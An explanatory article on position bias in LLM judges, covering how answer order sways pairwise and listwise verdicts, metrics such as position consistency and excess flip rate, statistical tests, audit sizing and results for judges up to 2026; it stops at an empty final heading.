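# Making LLM judges insensitive to the order of answers: measurement, ranking and judge design

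## How an LLM judge compares answers and how order enters the verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or ranks answers written by other models or by people. Researchers turned to such judges in 2023, when chat assistants had become good at open-ended requests such as drafting a letter or explaining a theory. These requests have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such counts often miss the deeper qualities of a text. An LLM judge reads the answers themselves, but its verdict can change when the same answers appear in a different order.

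As *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes it, an LLM judge receives one or more answers, an instruction on how to evaluate them, criteria such as accuracy or fluency, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation and occasionally with advice on how to improve the answer.

Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench rank models by a judge's verdicts. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and the user gets the one that the judge rates highest. Developers also turn verdicts into rewards for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula in which the judge checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total of the positive weights. An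 answer that meets criteria of weight 5 and 2 but misses one of weight 3 gets a reward of 7/10. When any of these uses relies on comparing answers, an order effect can misplace a model in a ranking, give the user the weaker answer or introduce an error into training.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Ten answers need ten calls, and since each prompt holds a single answer, the answers have no order. The drawback is that two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score.

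Pairwise judging puts two answers side by side. A cut-down prompt looks like this:

```
Question: {question}
Answer A: {first answer}
Answer B: {second answer}
Which answer is better? Give a short reason, then write A, B or tie.
```

Some designs don't allow ties, so the judge must choose one answer. Others split the tie into two verdicts, so the judge can call both answers good or both bad. Pairwise judging detects small differences better than separate scoring does, but the number of pairs grows quickly, with ten answers making 45 pairs.

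Listwise judging shows the model three or more answers at once and asks for a ranking or for the best one. It saves calls but allows many more possible orders. Two answers can appear in 2 orders, three in 6 and five in 120.

The three formats can disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 separately, yet pick the second when it compares them directly.

A prompt is a single string of text, so in the pairwise and listwise formats one answer has to come before another. The place an answer occupies is its slot. In the prompt above, the letters A and B belong to the slots, not the answers, so swapping the two answers also changes the letter each one gets.

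### The four outcomes of a swap

Suppose a judge compares two answers, X and Y, twice, once with X in slot A and once with Y in slot A. If it has to choose a winner each time, there are four possible pairs of verdicts.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins twice |
| B | A | Y wins twice |
| A | A | The first slot wins twice |
| B | B | The second slot wins twice |

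In the top two rows, the judge picks the same answer in both orders. In the bottom two, it picks the same slot, so a different answer wins each time. This change of winner is a flip. The judge writes the same letter twice when it flips, so an analyst who compares raw letters without translating them back to answers will count flips as consistent verdicts and consistent verdicts as flips. If the judge can also declare ties, it may pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other.

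The same judge can favor the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorts the order-dependent verdicts of several judges on SummEval, a collection of text summaries. GPT-4o-mini clearly leaned toward the second slot, choosing it in both orders in 273 of 329 such cases and the first slot in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second slot in both orders in 68 of 142 cases and the first in 38, and the other 36 fit neither pattern.

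### The findings of 2023

Two papers from the spring of 2023 made the problem widely known. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with those from ChatGPT and the weaker Alpaca-13B. The judges were GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The prompt included instructions to score each answer from 1 to 10 and to make sure that the order did not affect the judgment. Each judge scored every pair in both orders.

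| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna-13B wins from the first slot | Vicuna-13B wins from the second slot | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2 of 80 | 66 of 80 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 30 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 41 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 74 of 80 | 74 of 80 | 4 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, the order of the answers determined which model won. The paper's best-known figure, that Vicuna-13B could beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions, comes from the order that favoured Vicuna-13B; in the other order it won only two. The number of conflicting results is also 66, but this is a coincidence. GPT-4 favoured the first answer rather than the second, and its bias was weaker than ChatGPT's. An unchanged win rate does not show that the individual verdicts stayed the same: in the last row, Vicuna-13B won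 74 questions in both orders, but four results changed, so the changes must have cancelled out.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with ten in each of eight categories, including writing, role play, maths and coding. It became a standard test for chat models and the judges that grade them. To measure the order effect, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. In nearly all the other pairs, the judge chose whichever answer came first, and Claude-v1 did this for 75.0% of all pairs.

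In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan, and its verdict flipped when the answers were swapped. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and praised its advice on dress code. When Vicuna-13B's answer came first, GPT-4 called that one more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Both explanations read well, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect that the order had affected the verdict.

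The same judge can favour different slots in different experiments. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the second slot in the experiment of Wang and colleagues but the first in that of Zheng and colleagues, who used other answers and a different prompt. When they added three worked examples to their prompt, GPT-3.5 favoured the second slot instead. Renaming the two assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, which suggests that part of its lean was towards the name "Assistant A". Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text caused the lean, but left the question open.

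Both teams found that the effect of order depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the first study, GPT-4's verdicts were fairly stable when its scores for the two answers differed by 3 points or more, and unstable when they differed by 1 or less. In the second, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the closely matched Claude-v1. The problem therefore occurs mostly with pairs of almost equal quality. People also disagree about such pairs, which is why Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, doubt that every inconsistent verdict on them is a defect of the judge.

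Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance in five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 in two older judges.

### Position bias, chance and misjudged quality

Position bias is a systematic effect of an answer's position on the verdict. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define it as a tendency to favour solutions for their position in the prompt. A single flip does not prove position bias, because a judge may also change its verdict by chance when it receives the identical prompt again. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so two runs can differ. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports such changes at rates of 0.13–0.24% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

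A judge that decides by coin toss has no position bias, yet half of all pairs flip, because each of the four outcomes in the table above comes up a quarter of the time. With a judge that always writes A, every pair flips, but resending the same prompt never changes its verdict, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only repeats the prompt.

Real judges come close to the second case. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and measured a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. On MT-Bench, over both orders, the share of wins for one slot was 19 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

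Comparing the effect of swapping the answers with that of resending the same prompt separates the influence of order from random variation. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) made this comparison in *Will the Judge Flip?*, using four small open models on 100 pairs with random sampling switched off. Resending the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model, so chance cannot explain those flips. They point out that a flip shows only that order mattered for that pair. To learn whether a judge favours one slot in general, one has to count how often each slot wins over many pairs.

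A judge can also be wrong about quality. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to the question of how many whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer was 19, which is correct, and the other was 20. The prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself first, but it reproduced the mistaken working behind the answer of 20 and declared 20 correct. GPT-4 got 19 when asked the question on its own. A mistake like this need not depend on the order of the answers, and a judge that makes it in both orders will look consistent.

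### Log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

Log-odds are useful for ranking several systems from pairwise verdicts and for explaining why near-ties flip so easily. If an answer wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) has log-odds of 1.10, and a 25% chance has log-odds of −1.10.

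The Bradley–Terry model, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959, gives every system a score s and sets the log-odds that one system beats another equal to the difference between their scores:

log-odds(X beats Y) = s(X) − s(Y), or P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

Suppose X has a score of 1.10, Y of 0 and Z of −0.69. X then beats Y with a probability of 75%, since their scores differ by 1.10, and Y beats Z with a probability of 67%. X and Z differ by 1.79, so the model predicts that X beats Z with a probability of 86%, even if the two were never compared directly. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because only the differences count. In practice, one looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

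A fixed increase in log-odds changes the chance of winning most when the two answers are closely matched. Adding 1 to log-odds of 0 raises the chance from 50% to 73%, while adding 1 to log-odds of 4 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. If an answer's position adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, swapping the order will flip the verdict on near-ties but not on lopsided pairs, as both teams observed in 2023.

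However, the plain model has no term for the slot, so it fits one score difference per pair, whichever answer came first. If everything that Vicuna-13B did not win counts as a loss, GPT-4's verdicts in the table above give it 41 wins in 80 against ChatGPT from the first slot and 19 in 80 from the second. The first result puts Vicuna-13B 0.05 above ChatGPT, and the second puts it 1.17 below. A benchmark that always showed Vicuna-13B first would have rated the two models almost equal, and its fitted scores would not have revealed the other result.

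### Order invariance does not imply accuracy

A judge is order-invariant if it gives the same verdict for every ordering of the same answers. For pairs, *LLMAdBench* (2026) states that after a swap, a verdict of A must become B, B must become A, and a tie must stay a tie. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore counts as a failure. If the judge returns a signed score for the first answer over the second, the swap should change only the sign. For a list of five answers, the verdict must be the same in all 120 orders.

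A judge can be insensitive to order and still give the wrong verdict. One that always picks the longer answer, for example, is completely insensitive to order. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. They warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Shaik and colleagues used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so they could check verdicts against known answers. When swapping the answers flips a judge's verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the judge scores 50% on those pairs whatever its ability. On pairs where the verdict did not flip, their four models matched the correct label only 60–69% of the time.

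## Measuring the order effect in a judge

An audit of the order effect takes three calls per pair of answers: one in each order and an exact repeat of one of them. The repeat lets the auditor separate the effect of order from chance. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench but towards the first on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The slot that GPT-3.5 favoured also varied in the experiments of 2023. An audit therefore has to use the same prompt, settings and kind of answers that will be used in practice.

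### The procedure

1. Draw pairs from the answers the judge will have to compare, and include near-ties, meaning pairs of almost equal quality. Record how far apart the two answers in each pair are.
2. Decide at random, for each pair, which answer goes first in the first call.
3. Send the pair, then send it again with the two answers swapped. Change nothing else in the prompt.
4. Resend one of the two prompts exactly as it was.
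5. Save every raw reply, translate the letters back into answers, and sort the verdicts into wins for either answer, ties and replies without a verdict.
6. Before looking at any results, write down how large an order effect would be acceptable.

The overall figure depends largely on the mix of pairs in step 1. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts by how easy they are to understand. It picked the same text in both orders for 80% of all pairs, but this rate was 96% in the quarter of pairs whose teacher ratings differed most and 66% in the quarter whose ratings were closest. A test set without near-ties would have made the same judge look almost free of the order effect, so an audit should report close and distant pairs separately.

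How close two systems are in quality should be measured independently of the judge under test, for example with human ratings. Shi and colleagues calculate each system's win rate from the judge's verdicts, counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, and define the quality gap as the distance of this win rate from 50%. If all of a system's comparisons flip when the answers are swapped, its win rate is exactly 50% and its gap is zero. Part of the link they report between small gaps and frequent flips therefore follows from how they define the gap.

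Step 4 is necessary even with random sampling switched off. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, reduced the inconsistency of two OpenAI judges but did not remove it. Some models don't offer this setting. Repetition alone isn't enough, though. Google's guidance on auditing judges, summarised by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, starts with scoring the same output several times, which can't reveal an order effect.

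### Position consistency and preference fairness

Suppose an audit covers 200 pairs, the judge has to choose a winner each time, and every reply contains a verdict.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 150 | 150 of 300 |
| First slot wins twice | 36 | 72 of 72 |
| Second slot wins twice | 14 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | 200 | 222 of 400 |

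Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders:

position consistency = consistent pairs / all pairs = 150 / 200 = 0.75

So a quarter of the verdicts flip. The first slot wins 222 of 400 verdicts, or 55.5%. This looks like a much smaller problem because every consistent pair gives each slot one win, and flips towards opposite slots cancel out. With 25 flips in each direction, each slot would win exactly 50% of the verdicts, but a quarter of the verdicts would still depend on order. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the guide to pairwiseLLM, an R package for comparing texts with LLM judges, reports a similar real case. With one prompt, Kimi K2 chose the first text in 48.2% of its verdicts but flipped on about 20% of the pairs.

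If the judge can declare ties, the audit needs a rule for counting them. Shi and colleagues count a tie in both orders as consistent. When the judge picks the first slot in one order and declares a tie in the other, they count the pair as a lean towards the first slot, and likewise for the second. *BayesJudge* leaves ties out of its count of biased cases. Because different rules can produce different figures from the same verdicts, audits should report the count for each combination of verdicts across the two orders.

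Preference fairness, the second measure from Shi and colleagues, describes the direction of the flips. It looks more complicated than it is. Let F be the number of pairs that go to the first slot, S the number that go to the second, and n the number of all pairs. The raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

raw score = S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S) = (S² − F²)/(F + S) = S − F

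The weights cancel, leaving a simple difference. The final step rescales this difference to run from −1 to 1:

preference fairness = 2 × (raw score − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) − 1

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest raw scores the judge could reach. If every pair went to the first slot, the raw score would be −n, and if every pair went to the second, it would be +n. Putting these limits in gives

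preference fairness = (S − F)/n = (14 − 36)/200 = −0.11

A negative preference fairness means that the judge leans towards the first slot, and 0 means that the two directions balance. The slot win rate equals 0.5 minus half the preference fairness (here, 0.5 + 0.055 = 0.555), so it contains the same information, and neither measure can replace position consistency.

Preference fairness therefore also can't be further from 0 than the share of inconsistent pairs. In Shi and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Scout reaches this limit on DevBench, with a consistency of 0.12 and a preference fairness of 0.88, so practically all its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second slot. They also observe that more consistent judges tend to be fairer. That trend is partly arithmetic, because a judge with few inconsistent pairs can't have a preference fairness far from 0.

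Some papers report the share of flips that go to the first slot, here 36 of 50, or 0.72. This share does not measure how common flips are. A judge with three flips in a thousand pairs, all towards the first slot, would score 1. Sign conventions also differ between papers, so it is safer to name the slot in words. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies with a model called Jev, a negative value means a lean towards the second slot.

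### Subtracting chance

Some of the 50 flips in the example may have nothing to do with order. Shi and colleagues check for this with repetition stability. They send each prompt several times, take the share of replies that agree with the most common verdict, and average this share over all prompts:

repetition stability = (1/N) × Σ (count of the most common verdict / number of repeats)

N is the number of prompts, and the sum runs over all of them. A prompt with the verdicts A, A and B contributes 2/3. When there are few repeats, even the lowest possible score is high. With two options and three repeats, as in their MT-Bench test, the most common verdict always has at least two of the three votes, and a judge that picks at random averages 0.75. A stability of 0.85 is therefore only 0.10 higher than random picking would give.

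The excess flip rate of Lukassen and colleagues is easier to interpret. It is the share of verdicts changed by the swap minus the share changed by the repeat. If resending the prompt changes 16 of the 200 verdicts in the example, or 8%, then

excess flip rate = 25% − 8% = 17 percentage points

A judge that tosses a coin has an excess of 0, and one that always writes A has an excess of 100 points.

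Lukassen and colleagues prove that the excess never overstates the effect of order, as long as chance changes verdicts as often after a swap as on a repeat. Let q be the share of verdicts that order changes, r the share that chance changes, and s the share that both change. With two possible verdicts, a second change undoes the first, so the pairs in s look unchanged after the swap:

share changed by the swap = q + r − 2s

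share changed by the repeat = r

excess = q − 2s, which is at most q

If order and chance act independently, s equals q × r and the excess is q × (1 − 2r). Dividing the excess by 1 − 2r then gives q, which in the example is 0.17/0.84, or about 20%, a little more than the measured 17 points. Lukassen and colleagues advise against this correction. Chance and order probably both affect near-ties, so independence is doubtful, and the division magnifies the noise of the least consistent judges.

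The repeat should cover all pairs. If only 50 of the 200 prompts were resent and 4 verdicts changed, the rate would again be 8%, but its 95% interval would run from about 3% to 19%, compared with 5% to 13% for 16 changes in 200.

A flip rate from another paper may not be the right number to subtract. Yagubyan sent each of 29 pairs to the judge 50 times and defined the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. If a judge splits 90 to 10 on a pair, this rate is 10%, but two randomly chosen calls disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers across the 50 calls, so the average rate of 13.6% combines the effects of order and chance, which can't be separated using the average alone.

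### Testing for an effect and for a direction

An order effect raises two questions that need separate tests: whether order matters at all, and whether the judge favours one slot.

Lukassen and colleagues answer the first question with a permutation test. If order had no effect, a swapped prompt would be just another repeat, so the labels "swap" and "repeat" on the two replies would be interchangeable. The test randomly exchanges the labels within each pair and recalculates the excess, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose excess, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. In the example, it is below 0.001 no matter how much the 50 changes from the swap overlap with the 16 from the repeat.

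The second question concerns only the 50 flips. If the judge favoured neither slot, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 14 would be 0.0026. The lean towards the first slot is therefore hard to explain by luck. This is the exact McNemar test, which is preferable to the usual approximation because the two can give different answers in borderline cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions in which the approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

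A common mistake is to test the 222 first-slot verdicts out of 400 as if all 400 were independent coin tosses. This gives a p-value of about 0.03, more than ten times the correct one. The naive test treats the 300 verdicts from consistent pairs as random, but they always split evenly between the slots because each pair gives each slot one win. pairwiseLLM used the naive test in its archived results from 2025 and has since replaced it with the exact test on inconsistent pairs.

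The order of the answers can change a judge's verdicts without favouring either slot overall. With 25 flips in each direction, the McNemar test would detect no bias towards either slot, but the permutation test would still show that order changes verdicts. *LLMAdBench* therefore reports two figures for each judge: the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, and an estimate of the judge's bias towards one slot.

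### Intervals that respect shared questions

Lukassen and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the size of the effect, which a p-value does not measure. They draw items from the data at random with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, the interval for the 17-point excess is roughly 10 to 24 points, assuming that whether the swap changes the judge's verdict on a pair is independent of whether the repeat does.

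This calculation assumes that each pair comes from a different question. Often several pairs share a question, for instance when a benchmark compares five pairs of systems on each of 40 questions. If a question produces many close answers, the verdicts on all five pairs may flip together, so the 200 pairs contain less information than 200 independent pairs would. Drawing whole questions instead of single pairs accounts for this, as long as each drawn question includes all its pairs, in both orders and with the repeats.

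Correlation between pairs from the same question can make the estimate considerably less precise. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, a protocol for testing language models for unequal treatment of social groups, assume a correlation of 0.3 between pairs built from the same template. With the same correlation and five pairs per question, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 pairs are worth only about 91 independent ones. The interval for a consistency of 0.75 widens from 0.69–0.81 to 0.66–0.84. The McNemar test also assumes independent pairs. An analyst can instead choose at random, for each question, whether to reverse the direction of all its flips, and check how often the resulting lean is at least as strong as the observed one.

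Pairs can also share answers. The 20 writing samples in the pairwiseLLM guide make 190 pairs, with each sample in 19 of them. Resampling by question doesn't help in this case, and the guide recommends a statistical review before drawing formal conclusions.

### How many pairs an audit needs

The tolerance from step 6 turns the interval into a decision. Lukassen and colleagues set it at 5 points. They report a bias only if the whole interval of the excess lies above the tolerance, and no bias if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is unclear. By this rule, the judge in the example fails. With 439 pairs, their interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash ran from −1 to 3 points, which means no bias. The interval for Claude Haiku 5.5 ran from 2 to 9, so the same number of pairs was not enough to decide.

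The margin is a judgement call. A larger order effect is acceptable when comparing a strong system with a weak one than when distinguishing between two versions of the same model.

For planning, Kotawala gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for two slots:

n = 7.85 × v / d²

Here d is the difference the audit should be able to detect, and v is the variance of the values for single pairs. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a lean, a pair's value is 1 if the first slot wins in both orders, −1 if the second slot does, and 0 if the judge is consistent, so the variance is the flip rate minus d².

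The same formula can be used to plan an audit meant to show that the excess is below the margin. Each pair then counts as 1 if only the swap changed the verdict, −1 if only the repeat did, and 0 otherwise. In this case, d is the margin minus the expected excess.

| Aim | Assumed judge | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a lean of 11 points | 25% of pairs flip | about 155 |
| Detect a lean of 5 points | 25% of pairs flip | about 780 |
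| Detect a lean of 5 points | 10% of pairs flip | about 310 |
| Show that the excess is below 5 points | 4% change on a swap, 3% on a repeat | about 345 |
| Show that the excess is below 5 points | 10% change on a swap, 9% on a repeat | about 930 |

The last two rows assume that no verdict changes both times. If pairs share questions, the numbers have to be multiplied by a factor like the 2.2 above.

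The table shows that the smallest order effect an audit can detect depends on how often the judge's verdicts change as well as on the number of pairs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons of video models, where the smallest detectable difference depends on the number of items and how often the two sides disagree. A stable judge therefore needs a smaller audit than an erratic one. A pilot with 50 pairs gives a first estimate of the flip rate and of how often verdicts change on a repeat, and the formula then gives the size of the full audit.

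### Shifts that don't flip the verdict

Swapping the order of two answers can change how strongly a judge prefers one without changing which one it prefers. Suppose the judge gives answer X a 90% probability of being better when X comes first and 70% when it comes second. X wins both times, so the pair counts as consistent, even though the order changed the probability by 20 percentage points.

Such shifts are easiest to see in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them. When they swapped the answers, the typical model changed its verdict about as often as it kept the verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points. A shift matters little if the evaluation only counts wins, but it matters a great deal if a developer uses the probability as a training reward, because the order of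 the answers then changes the reward even when the verdict stays the same.

The probability a judge assigns to its verdict also helps predict whether the verdict will flip. Across most of the biases that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including position, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

The shift is the average change in an answer's probability when the answer moves to the second slot. It is compared with a noise floor, the average size of the change when the same prompt is sent again. The noise floor was 0.3 percentage points for the typical model but about 10 for Solar Decide, so a shift that is meaningful in one judge can be indistinguishable from noise in another.

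Since the shift is an average of positive and negative changes, it can be close to zero in a judge that reacts strongly to order. *JEV versus LLMs* found a shift of 3.6 points towards the second-listed statement in one study and 0.3 points towards the first in another, but the flip rates were almost identical, at 8.8% and 8.5%. An audit should therefore also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, and compare that with the noise floor.

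Judges that write text show subtler signs of the order effect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original machine-learning proposal from a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed its reported confidence and the length of its reasoning.

### Lists of three or more answers

Shi and colleagues rotate longer lists of answers, because trying every order would take too many calls. Three answers appear as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so each answer occupies each slot once. A list of p answers therefore needs p calls. The judge picks the best answer each time, and a list counts as consistent if the same answer wins in every rotation.

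The drawback of rotations is that they keep neighbours together. With three answers, answer 2 directly follows answer 1 in two of the three orders and never directly precedes it. If an answer benefits from coming right after a weak one, rotations don't separate that benefit from a slot effect. Randomly selecting from all possible orders avoids this problem but needs more lists to balance the slots.

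Consistency figures for lists and pairs are not comparable. A judge that picks at random is consistent on half of all pairs, but on only one in nine lists of three and one in 625 lists of five, because the same answer has to win in every rotation. A drop in consistency from pairs to lists therefore does not prove that longer lists make the judge more biased. For the same reason, measuring the excess flip rate on a list requires as many exact repeats as there are rotations.

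Shi and colleagues extend preference fairness to lists of three or more answers by comparing the first slot with all the others combined. A score of zero then no longer means the judge is neutral, because a judge that spreads its choices evenly over three slots gives two thirds of them to the combined group. Counting the wins for each slot is clearer. When each list is judged in every rotation, a judge that picks the same answer each time gives every slot exactly one win. In an audit of 100 lists of three, each slot should therefore get about 100 of the 300 wins, and any surplus comes from lists where the judge's pick changed with the order.

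*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies how the order of the criteria in a grading prompt affects a judge's scores. It tabulates how far each criterion's average score at each position is from its overall average. The same method works for judges that score a list of answers. With answers in place of criteria, the table can show a preference for the middle or the end of the list that a single number would not reveal.

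### Three ways to miss an order effect

The first is to show the better answer first every time. The data in CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues used, came in this order, and they had to shuffle it. Suppose the judge in the 200-pair example picks the better answer in 120 of its 150 consistent pairs. If the better answer always came first, the 36 pairs where the judge picks the first slot in both orders would count as correct too, and it would score 156 of 200, or 78%. If the better answer always came second, it would score 134, or 67%. Its real accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 72.5%. Running only one order is also a problem when the correct answers aren't known. If the first slot wins 60% of the time, the judge may favour it, or the better answers may have been there more often.

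Another mistake is to drop failed replies without reporting them. Shi and colleagues list a position consistency of 0.92 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on DevBench, the highest for that benchmark in their main table, but the model failed to give a usable judgment in 96% of cases, and they mark the result as invalid. Failures are rarely random. Lukassen and colleagues found that most failures in their tests occurred on role-play items with sexual content. A simple safeguard is to calculate the consistency twice, counting all dropped pairs first as inconsistent and then as consistent. If the example had started with 220 pairs and 20 had dropped out for lack of a verdict, the consistency could be anywhere from 68% (150 of 220) to 77% (170 of 220).

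An undecided judge can wrongly appear to prefer the first slot. Three of the eight typed decision models always returned A when they gave both answers the same probability, so Lukassen and colleagues treated these replies as no verdict.

A non-significant result does not prove that a judge has no order effect. An audit of 50 pairs with 9 flips to the first slot and 4 to the second has a p-value of 0.27, although the lean is almost as strong as in the example. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact test of this kind can't reach significance with fewer than six flips, even if they all go in the same direction. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculate that with 15 flips, the true split has to be about 84 to 16 for the test to detect it four times out of five. They require every report of "no evidence of an effect" to include the smallest effect the test could have detected.

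Large audits have the reverse problem. Lukassen and colleagues found statistically significant effects in 81 of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a bias test, but only 43 exceeded the 5-point margin. When a judge almost never changes its verdict by chance, a handful of flips is enough for statistical significance, whether or not they matter for the evaluation.

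## How large the order effect is in current judges

Two papers from October 2026 report order effects of very different sizes. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 4% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever answer came second, in both orders, on 794 pairs, probably out of 1,000. The difference comes partly from the judges and partly from the pairs, the prompt and the way of counting.

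### LLM judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues found the smallest effects. They gave the same 439 pairs of answers to five LLM judges from 2026 and two older ones. The pairs came from public preference datasets, with questions ranging from coding to role play. The researchers told the judges to ignore the order of the answers, give a short explanation and then choose A or B, without allowing ties.

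| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | Verdicts changed by a repeat | Excess flip rate in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o, version of May 2024 | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
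| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |

Both older judges strongly favoured the answer in the first slot. When an answer moved from the first slot to the second, its share of wins fell by 36 to 42 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 22 to 23 points with GPT-4o. With four of the 2026 judges, the same move changed the share by at most 2 points. Qwen3.8-27B still favoured the first slot, by 6 to 8 points.

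All seven judges received the same pairs and prompt, so the comparison is good evidence that newer models react less to order. Lukassen and colleagues write that position bias has "almost disappeared" from the LLM judges of 2026. Five models and one prompt are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the models may have seen some of the public pairs in training. The intervals are also wide enough that the true excess of Qwen3.8-27B could be as high as 10.

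### Typed decision models

Typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, are much more sensitive to order than the LLM judges of 2026. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed models on the same 439 pairs, and all eight were more sensitive than any of those judges.

| Model | Excess flip rate in points (95% interval) | Favoured slot |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | 24 (20 to 29) | second |
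| Kev 4B | 19 (15 to 23) | second |
| Clef Flash | 19 (16 to 23) | second |
| Solar Decide | 15 (11 to 20) | first |
| Clef | 14 (11 to 17) | second |
| D1 | 12 (9 to 16) | first |
| Jev 1.13 | 8 (6 to 11) | second |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 (5 to 10) | neither |

Perplexity Decider's flips cancel out: moving an answer to the second slot left its overall share of wins practically unchanged.

Two of these models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, can be compared with their base model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of 6 points when it judged in text. Clef's excess was 14 points. Perplexity Decider's was 8, too close to 6 to count as a difference. The experiment can't show why Clef is more sensitive than its base model, because the extra training, the format of the request, the missing explanation and the way of reading off the verdict all changed at once.

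The result for Jev agrees with earlier work. Lukassen and colleagues cite two other papers in which swapping the answers changed between 3.7% and 11.1% of Jev's verdicts.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second slot

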